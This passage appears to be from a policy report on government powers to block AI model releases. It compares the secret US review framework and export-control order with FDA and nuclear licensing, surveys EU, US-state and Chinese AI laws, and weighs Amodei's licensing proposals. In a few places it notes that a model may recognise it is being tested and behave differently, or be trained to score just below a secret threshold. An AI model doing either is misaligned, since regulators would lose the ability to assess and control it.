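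OpenAI got gentler treatment, with a request, a phone call and time to prepare. This could reflect favouritism, or it could be because OpenAI had not yet released its model, which made a quiet agreement much easier. Nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right, because the government published neither its evidence nor a standard that it could apply to both companies. The lack of disclosure is a good argument against the procedure even if every official acted in good faith.

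### The review since August

The White House met its 1 August deadline for designing the voluntary review but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when it would start, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials presented it to selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said there was no plan to publish it.

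The public therefore knows little beyond the outline in the June order. Developers can ask whether a model counts as a covered frontier model and can offer up to 30 days' access. The tests concern hacking. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the review would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. The Cato Institute (2026) complained in August that the government would not reveal its criteria, which companies it had invited or which trusted partners would get early access.

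It is reasonable to keep the NSA's exact test secret, because developers who knew it could train a model to score just below the threshold. But that does not explain why the government hides the participants' names or the steps of the review. Smaller developers objected that they could not prepare for rules they were not allowed to read. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics fear the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

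Hidden criteria give officials more bargaining power in one respect, because a developer that does not know the threshold cannot be sure it is safe to ignore those officials. But secrecy also makes a refusal harder to defend, as the Fable case had shown. The White House had not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on 10 September, and it was still unpublished in October.

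Meanwhile, the government's testing centre, CAISI, was losing influence. Officials told it to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies put the June order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics feared politics would affect the centre's findings, while others hoped it would get more money and attention.

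The agency would benefit from more funding. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The NSA has far more resources and runs the classified tests. Even so, a government that can stop a release within hours but has few people to examine the model will depend heavily on tips from companies such as Amazon, some of which compete with the developer.

The administration has since put more weight on the companies' own controls. In September six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside audits. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the announced steps gives the government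 a say over a particular release.

No order like the one against Fable 5 has become public since June. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic presented their choices about later models, from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2, as their own. The government may have reviewed some of these models under the secret framework or asked for changes. The public learns of an informal request only if the company mentions it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

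## When does an approval agency refuse, and when does it give way?

No law required Anthropic to get approval before it launched Claude Fable 5, but companies need approval to sell a medicine or run a nuclear reactor. The best-studied agency with this kind of veto is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### How the FDA's veto works

No company may sell a prescription drug in the United States until the FDA has declared it safe and effective for its intended use. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians, explains that the developer, not the agency, runs the studies, and the FDA reviews the full reports. The main evidence usually comes from randomised trials, which assign patients at random either to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment.

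If the results do not convince the reviewers, the agency can refuse approval and tell the developer what is missing. The developer may then run another trial and apply again. An FDA reviewer who is merely unsure can therefore say no. In 1986, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers ended up trying to prove that the shuttle's booster would fail.

The developer also needs the agency's permission to test a new drug on people, so the two sides discuss the evidence years before the final decision. A company that expects a small trial to lead to a refusal will run a larger one or drop the drug. The number of refusals is therefore a poor guide to the veto's strength, as it is with presidential vetoes.

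### Reputation and the people who are waiting

Most regulators can act only once a product is on sale, by fining the company or seizing the goods. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter stresses in *Reputation and Power* (2007) that few agencies can keep products out of a market altogether. The FDA has fewer resources than most agencies, but its veto gives it influence over medical research, advertising and everyday practice. That influence extends abroad, because drug companies everywhere make much of their profit in the United States.

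Carpenter thinks the FDA owes much of this power to its reputation. The public has mostly seen it as a protector of patients that gets the science right, and drug companies see it as a strict enforcer. A company that believes the FDA will turn down a weak application has a reason to prepare a strong one. Politicians also have more to lose from attacking an agency that voters trust.

On this account, the agency should be most careful where a mistake would be public. If it approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, it has to admit the error when it withdraws the drug. A slow review or a refusal damages its reputation only if people notice the patients who are waiting for the drug.

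Patients played almost no part in FDA decisions as late as the 1970s. AIDS activists then drew attention to the wait for new drugs. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation*, a book on drug policy in the United States and Europe, quotes the view that FDA staff had not realised they were "protecting people to death". Carpenter's 2002 analysis of about 450 drugs found shorter reviews for diseases with wealthy patient organisations and those with more press coverage. His theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that pressure shortened the reviews, because those diseases may also have had more promising drugs.

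*Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the history but finds the book less useful on what moves regulators. One difficulty is that a theory based on reputation can explain almost any decision after the fact. It can say the FDA refused a drug to protect its name for caution, or approved it to avoid angering patients. The theory is more convincing when it predicts something measurable, such as how long the FDA will take to review a drug.

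### Approvals just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, and the FDA agreed to deadlines in return. Since 1997 the standard deadline has been ten months, and six for priority drugs. Either an approval or a refusal meets the deadline. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine, in *Prescription for Error?* (2008), that missing a deadline damages the agency's reputation but does not lose it money.

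Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect of these deadlines in a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. They used approval times for every new molecular entity (a drug with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and looked for changes in timing after the deadlines began. They also compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US label.

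The first version of Carpenter's study found such problems in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. After the FDA pointed out errors in the data, Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" warnings but said the agency's records had missed many too. He published his raw data with a 151-page memo. *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, from KFF Health News, reports his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

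That is roughly 13 drugs against 11. The numbers are small, but if both groups carried the same risk, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. The cause is less clear. Reviewers may have approved some drugs too hastily, or drugs with worrying data may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often.

The second explanation cannot account for everything, because approvals began to cluster before the deadlines only after Congress introduced them. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems. Still, patients got these drugs sooner, and a drug with a severe warning can be well worth having. The results are evidence that deadlines make some approvals worse, but they don't establish that the FDA should have no deadlines.

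### Aduhelm and the advisory committee

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts whether to approve a difficult drug. The committee can only advise, but its advice usually matters. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, reports that a larger share of votes in favour makes approval more likely and faster. When the agency disagrees with a committee, it is usually the more cautious of the two.

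Aduhelm was an exception. Biogen developed it to treat Alzheimer's disease by clearing amyloid plaques, deposits of protein in the brain. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted they would fail. A later analysis with more data found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. About four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, though many of them had no symptoms.

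In November 2020, the FDA asked its committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug to be sold if it improves a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For Aduhelm, the surrogate was the amount of plaque. The agency had not asked the committee to vote on that basis for approval, and three members resigned.

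The FDA's defenders could point out that Alzheimer's is fatal and had few treatments, and that patient groups wanted aducanumab. A related drug, lecanemab, later cleared plaque and modestly slowed decline in a large trial, which gives some support to using plaque as a surrogate for clinical benefit. But the FDA did not have those results when it approved aducanumab in 2021, and a congressional investigation later criticised how closely its staff had worked with Biogen, the drug's maker.

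The committee's objection could not keep Aduhelm off the market, but it gave others grounds to refuse the drug. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had no say over approval, but it did more to stop the drug than the committee's vote did when it limited payment in 2022 largely to patients in clinical trials. Few people could afford the drug, which Biogen had first priced at $56,000 a year, and the company discontinued it in 2024.

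A similar dispute took place five years earlier over eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which disables boys and kills most of them in their twenties or thirties. *Patient Participation in Drug Approvals* (2017) describes patients and their advocates testifying before the committee in a packed ballroom. The committee narrowly voted against the drug, and the FDA's own reviewers opposed it, but the head of the agency's drug centre approved it. In both cases the disease was severe, the patients were organised and the evidence was thin. Carpenter's theory would predict that the agency gives way under these conditions, though two cases prove little.

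### What the two errors cost

An approval agency can err by approving a harmful or useless product or by refusing a useful one. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to weigh these errors for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. Their approach resembles the safety officer's blocking threshold, except that it uses patients' losses instead of the officer's own.

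The FDA's usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. It is the same for every disease. The 2015 working paper of the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, calculates a separate standard for each disease in these steps:

1. Score the disease from 0 to 1 for how much health it costs the average patient, counting both deaths and disability.
2. Score the side effects of a useless drug. They use 0.07 for every drug, based on national data on harm from medical treatment.
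3. Assume that a new drug is equally likely to work or to be useless with side effects.
4. Find the trial size and the passing mark that minimise the expected harm to all patients, including those in the trial.

The quantity to minimise is:

expected harm = *p*₀*c*₁(*N*α + *n*) + *p*₁*c*₂*N*(β + γ*n*)

*p*₀ is the chance that the drug is useless, and *p*₁ is the chance that it works. *c*₁ is the score for side effects, *c*₂ is the score for the disease, and *N* is the number of patients with the disease. The trial puts *n* people in each group. A useless drug passes with probability α, and a useful one fails with probability β. The small number γ represents the harm from delay, since each extra participant makes everyone else wait longer for a drug that works.

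| Disease | Severity score | Best chance of approving a useless drug (α) | Resulting chance of refusing a useful one (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
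| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The 2019 version gives 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this measure, the FDA is far too strict about pancreatic cancer drugs and somewhat too lenient about prostate cancer drugs.

The model's best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group. If the FDA applied its usual 2.5% standard to that trial, it would refuse about 19% of the useful drugs, compared with about 1% under the model's more lenient standard. In the model, refusing a useful drug harms a patient about ten times as much as taking a useless one, so the lenient standard does much less harm overall.

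However, the result depends heavily on assuming that half of all new drugs work. If only one in ten did, the same formula would put the best standard for pancreatic cancer at about 4%. The model also leaves out money, and it assigns the same side effects to a useless drug whether the drug is for a mild illness or for cancer. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, which makes its real standard much stricter than 2.5%.

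The calculation would not have settled the argument over Aduhelm either. The best standard for Alzheimer's drugs is about twice as lenient as the usual one, but the dispute was over two trials with conflicting results and whether reducing plaque slowed patients' decline.

The FDA has not adopted a standard that varies in this way. In January 2026 it issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The first design method it describes still fixes the chance of approving a useless drug, which somewhat disappointed one commentator (*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, 2026).

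### Too slow or too lax

Critics have attacked the FDA from both sides for decades. A 1977 essay carried by the Cato Institute described one school that thought the agency approved drugs too readily and another that thought it refused too many, with no obvious way to decide between them.

Critics who find the agency too slow say that it gets blamed for approving bad drugs but not for delaying good ones, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and reported in the news. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) describes people who die waiting for a good drug as lying in an "invisible graveyard". A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also argues that fear of blame has made reviewers demand too much certainty.

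They also have historical evidence. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that drugs work, not just that they are safe. According to the opinion piece *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the change had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety. The piece also cites William Wardell, who documented in 1974 that some drugs reached Americans years after they reached patients in other countries. The harm from such delays depends on how good the missing drugs were, because the 1962 law was meant to keep useless ones out.

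Some of the agency's own staff find it too lax. David Graham worked on drug safety at the FDA for almost 20 years and says he helped get ten drugs off the market. In *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?*, he describes the agency's mission as "to approve drugs and make industry happy". The companies under review pay fees that fund much of the reviewers' work, which can make the agency more lax.

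Faster procedures have also become common. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, finds that over half of the approved products used at least one special designation or expedited pathway. Since 1992, more than one approval in ten has relied on a surrogate endpoint. These procedures may be too lenient on drugs like Aduhelm, but they also address some of the complaints about delay.

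Both groups can be right about different drugs. The agency may be too slow with a promising treatment for a small, unorganised group of dying patients, and too quick with one that has a deadline and many people campaigning for it. An average review time would not reveal either mistake.

### A refusal for missing information

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether anyone may build and run a nuclear reactor in the United States. In March 2020 the company Oklo applied to build Aurora, a small 1.5-megawatt reactor in Idaho. According to GAIN's *NRC Denies Oklo Combined License Application* (2022), the commission planned to have Oklo fill the gaps in its application first, and then to review the design.

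The NRC (2022) denied Oklo's Aurora application during the first step of its review, after almost 22 months of meetings, audits and requests for information. It did so because Oklo had not supplied enough information on several key topics. It did not find that Aurora was unsafe. In its letter to the company, *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), the NRC relied on a rule that lets its staff deny an application for insufficient information alone.

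The denial was "without prejudice", meaning Oklo could apply again. Power Magazine's *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2022) reports that Oklo said it was eager to keep working with the commission. This kind of refusal is relatively easy to make because the agency does not have to prove a danger and the applicant keeps its chance. In this case, there were also no dying patients waiting for Aurora.

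It can also be unfair, because an agency that is slow or does not understand a new design can keep asking for more information and then blame the applicant. The public documents on Oklo do not settle how much the company was at fault, but the commission did at least state its grounds for refusing.

### From drugs and reactors to AI models

Several proposals would give a government agency a similar veto over AI models, including the detailed scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024). The rule in the Oklo case carries over most easily. An agency could refuse a model because the developer has not handed over its test results, even if nobody agrees on how dangerous the model is.

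Deciding which results are good enough would be harder for AI models than for drugs. A drug trial measures a known benefit in patients like those who will take the drug, but an AI model has countless uses, and attackers may invent new ones after the release. An AI model such as GPT-6 Astra can also behave differently because it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. No one has figures for AI like those Isakov and colleagues used for drugs, so the same calculation would not give a useful passing mark.

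AI models also go out of date much faster than medicines. A drug can sell for many years after a ten-month review, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. A review that long would take up most of a model's commercial life. An AI agency would need much shorter deadlines, such as the 30 days in the June 2026 executive order. The drug evidence suggests that more approvals would then go wrong, unless the agency had enough staff to finish in time or could pause the deadline when information was missing.

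An AI approval agency would struggle to find enough staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. Review speed seemed to depend much more on how much money there was for staff than on whether it came from fees. In 2008 the FDA expected to spend about $680 million on new drug reviews, nearly 70 times the present yearly budget of the government's AI testing centre. Fees could close that gap, but AI companies can pay experts far more than a government does. An agency that depends on the companies' money would also attract the criticism that Graham made of the FDA.

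A foreign drug company needs FDA approval to sell to Americans, but a foreign AI developer can publish its model's weights for Americans to download, whatever a US agency has decided. American developers will also warn that a refusal helps their rivals abroad, an argument that is much weaker for drugs. An agency still has some power over foreign companies that want to sell openly in the US market.

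Approval before a release does nothing about earlier internal use. It also comes too late if someone steals or leaks the model first, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out. A drug sitting in a warehouse is much less dangerous to outsiders than an unreleased model.

The largest difference between drugs and AI models may be who gets hurt. The case for a lenient standard for pancreatic cancer drugs is that the patients who bear the risk also stand to gain. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital's patients suffer whether or not they wanted the model. Someone who urgently needs the model for her own work cannot accept that risk for them.

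An AI agency could easily become too willing to approve releases, the opposite of the bias that critics see in the FDA. The victims of a bad drug are fairly easy to identify, but an AI agency might never learn which model a criminal had used. The developers and customers waiting for approval would know exactly who had delayed them. The bias might last at least until people traced a disaster to a model the agency had approved.

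## What power to block AI models do laws and bills give regulators?

Hardly any Western law lets officials keep an AI model off the market by withholding approval, as the FDA can with a drug. A law may let officials see a developer's test results, advise on them, fine the developer, order it to withdraw a model, or refuse a release in advance. American state laws mostly require disclosure and allow fines. The European Union can also order a model withdrawn, and China checks public AI services before they launch.

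### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model normally belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single calculations a computer performs). The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, in roughly these steps:

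1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it.
2. The Commission can demand documents and information about the model under Article 91.
3. If the documents do not settle the matter, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92.
4. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer meet its duties, reduce a serious and substantiated risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold talks first, and the Commission can make any promises from those talks about systemic risks binding.
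5. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 uses the word "request", but the fine for refusing makes it close to an order, and most developers would probably comply. Suppose a company sells $60 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe. The highest fine would be $1.8 billion. If withdrawing one model lost the company a tenth of its European sales, that would cost $100 million a month, so it could keep the model off the European market for 18 months before the loss equalled the fine.

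This is different from approval before release. If the Commission is halfway through its tests on the planned launch date, the developer may launch anyway, and the Commission has to build its case while people use the model. Under an approval rule, the developer would have to wait. The power to "restrict" a model may allow the Commission to make a request before launch, but only if it learns of the danger in time. In most cases, the Commission's powers probably don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

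The Act does require some AI systems for high-risk uses, such as certain medical devices, to pass an assessment before sale. The assessment covers a particular product and its use, and in many cases the maker carries it out itself.

The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Four months is short for a formal case, so there is hardly any enforcement practice yet. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

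### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with sales above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

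SB 53 doesn't let anyone in the state government refuse or delay a release. A developer has to publish a report on each new frontier model, but it may do so on the day of the release, so state officials may first read about the model's risks when everyone else does. The attorney general can sue for fines afterwards.

The value of SB 53 depends partly on what companies put in their frameworks. Anthropic has written a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". A developer cannot be fined for breaking a promise it left out of the legal document. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

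New York came closer to creating a power to block models. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought it close to the Californian law, cut the highest fine from $30 million to $3 million, and appear to have removed the ban. The act takes effect in January 2027, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the companies' reports.

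Even the original ban would not have let regulators block a release on their own. The developer would have judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and an attorney general who disagreed would have had to convince a court. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar ban, in 2024.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) groups Illinois' SB 315 with these two laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report incidents. Anthropic backed all three because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, and a detailed law written then might have missed the worst ones. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

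### China

Since 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have required a security assessment and registration before launch for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most public chatbots. In practice, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reviews the developer's filing and can ask for changes, so the developer needs something very like a sign-off, although on paper it only files information about its system. The regulator can also suspend a service later if the provider breaks the rules and does not correct the problem.

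The tests mainly cover the content of a model's answers. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers prepare one bank of questions the model should refuse and another it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. This is a rare case of a regulator limiting needless refusals as well as harmful answers. However, many of the answers are forbidden for political reasons, and a model can pass while being very good at cyberattacks.

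The rules cover services to the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only in its own research, or offers it only abroad, does not need this approval. DeepSeek's new policy on withholding weights therefore covers dangers that the registration was not designed for, but the company can change that policy itself.

### Congress and the White House

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. A developer that released one without taking part in the testing would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, and a court could set a higher amount. The minimum fine is about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

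The bill as introduced requires developers to take part in testing, but a model does not have to pass. The Department would learn what a model can do and report to Congress, with proposals for permanent oversight. If it found something alarming, it would have to rely on the developer's caution or another law to stop the release.

Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill had leaked by October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on another federal proposal, the Frontier Act, and finds it stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

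A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban resembles the rights that Calabresi and Melamed called inalienable, because it leaves developers no regulator to bargain with. But someone would still have to decide which models count as superintelligent, and companies would argue about that instead.

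The White House has preferred promises, such as the accord that six companies signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to outside audits, which could give their directors better information about the models. But a company can ignore a bad report or leave the accord without breaking any law.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Strongest power it gives an authority |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | None |
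| June 2026 executive order | In effect, voluntary for developers | To see a model before release, if the developer agrees |
| California's SB 53 | In force | To seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | To seek fines |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025 | To test models and penalise developers who release without taking part |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | To have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
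| China's Interim Measures | In force since 2023 | To hold up a public service before launch |
| Amodei's November outline | Proposal | To refuse a release, a training run or internal use |

### Amodei's proposals for licensing

Proposals to license AI models predate the present dispute. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. A year later, *Certified Safe* outlined a scheme that would require the largest projects to get approval before large-scale training and again before deployment. The difficulties it listed included deciding what a model must achieve before release and finding reliable tests.

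In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted test results to determine whether their release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought Trump's executive order, issued eight days earlier, should have made testing mandatory.

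Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator.

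The testers could be public bodies or private organisations that the state approves and inspects, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). The government could act only on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

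In this scheme, testers would be separate from the officials who decide on a model, which could help an understaffed agency. But if developers choose and pay the testers, the testers have a reason to be lenient, much as Boeing's representatives did, and a lot would depend on how strictly the state inspected them. Quartz (2026) describes the proposed authority as the power to "block or delay" releases. The wording of a bill would matter because a developer can wait out a delay.

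On 30 November Amodei published an outline with five principles for legislation, which reached further into the companies:

- *Risk assessment.* Developers would have to assess a new model before training it or using it internally, and not just before a release.
- *Testing and auditing.* The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Auditors would also stage attacks to see whether thieves could steal the model's weights.
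- *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to admit them, on the pattern of the supervisors who work inside banks.
- *A speed limit.* A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, probably with exceptions for safety research.
- *Pacing.* An agency would set thresholds of capability and block models that passed them without good enough safeguards.

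The details of the second and fifth principles come partly from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column that is hostile to the plan but summarises it at length. Under the plan, the government would have to follow a defined administrative process to block a model. The agency could also hold back a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if it posed no immediate danger. This power is much broader than the one the June essay described, and it would cover internal use, which most current laws do not.

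The speed limit would impose an automatic waiting period, so no official would have to refuse a release, prove a danger or take the blame for a delay, although the agency could extend it. The waiting period is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has set for itself.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took a similar position the same day, writing that progress beyond each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", as quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the FDA's does.

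The main argument for such a law is that a common rule makes a careful company less likely to lose customers to a careless one. The law also gives someone a duty to consider the people at risk who are not customers of either company.

### Protection for the leading companies

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Sunk costs and paperwork do burden small companies more. If testing a model cost $20 million, a developer with sales of $500 million would spend 4% of its sales, while one with sales of $60 billion would spend about 0.03%.

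Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by exempting developers below its limits on revenue and research spending. A critic quoted by Hot Air objects that sample legislation from Anthropic sets the compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1% of what today's leading models take and a tenth of California's threshold. The objection is strong if that bill omits the financial limits. If the bill keeps them, a small company could pass 10²⁵ FLOP and remain exempt, though a young company with few customers might still be covered if rich investors fund enough research spending.

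Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, thinks American developers want barriers they can define themselves because cheaper Chinese models are hurting them (Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*). The timing is also a commercial reason for suspicion, because Amodei called for a slower pace in September while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Karpf nonetheless agrees that competition can drive companies to take more risk. His complaint is about who should set the pace, which is a stronger argument against letting the industry regulate itself than against a regulator.

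The law is better judged by whether its rules would bind Anthropic when the company would rather not comply than by Amodei's motives. A power to block Anthropic's training runs and internal use of its models would bind it in this way.

### Political misuse

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, complains that Amodei's November essay has a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Amodei did at least ask for protection against political decisions in his June proposals.

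The strongest reply is that officials can already block a model without a licensing law, as they did when they used export controls against Fable 5. A statute with published criteria, a short list of risks and a right of appeal would give a company more protection than it had in June 2026, but only if it also limited officials' existing powers. Otherwise an administration that wanted to punish a developer could use whichever law was more convenient.

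Publishing the criteria would help even under the present voluntary system. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would supplement the June executive order with independent assessment and published criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models.

### Delay and foreign rivals

Sacks calls the plan a "DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait for tests while China won the AI race.

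A long queue for review is a realistic danger. Google introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If a single team had started in mid-October and needed 30 days to review each model, it would have finished the last one in mid-February. Four teams would have prevented most of that delay, and one review might cover several versions of the same model. The length of the queue therefore depends largely on how much Congress spends on testers.

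Chinese models are harder for an American agency to block, because it could not stop people from downloading models whose weights have been published. Hot Air says that Chinese companies published the weights of new leading models almost every month in 2026, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei, by contrast, puts the American lead over China at up to six to twelve months. A single index can hide large differences between models, but lawmakers should not assume that the lead will last.

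How much of the lead a law would use up depends on what it delays. A 30-day review before each release makes every model reach customers a month late, but the delays need not add up, because the developer can work on the next model during the review. Delays can add up if a model has to wait before it may help build its successor. If each generation took six months and had to wait an extra two, the company would be six months behind its old schedule after three generations. The real loss would be smaller, because older models could keep helping during the wait.

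Amodei would make up for the lost time by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres. Thezvi agrees that the United States has other ways to slow China and can take reasonable precautions. This reply depends on export controls working, which Hot Air doubts because China is finding other sources of computing power.

### Weak tests

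Desai also argues that nobody can enforce the pacing rule yet, because it depends on capability thresholds and Amodei concedes that the measures for them are still in development. Desai is right about precise thresholds, but a regulator could still refuse a model without measuring how intelligent it is, if the developer had not tested it properly or auditors had managed to steal its weights.

Thezvi supports mandatory tests and risk reports but worries that they will be too weak. The major developers already test their models, and he thinks a company could write a risk report that met the rules but revealed little. A licence might make things worse if a developer could use it as proof that it had been careful.

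Amodei's outline avoids part of this problem because a company that complied with the new law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The company would therefore have a reason to look for dangers that the official test missed. Unlike the leaked draft bill, the outline would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas, so California and New York could try a veto of their own.

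Casar objects that a regulator should not be able to approve some models at all. If a model is too powerful for people to control, a good test can only confirm that, and a poor one may lead the regulator to approve it. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that he believes AI can be built safely. A licensing agency would have to decide whether each model is safe, using tests that the model may be able to recognise as tests.

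## How can a veto be designed to hold without being abused?

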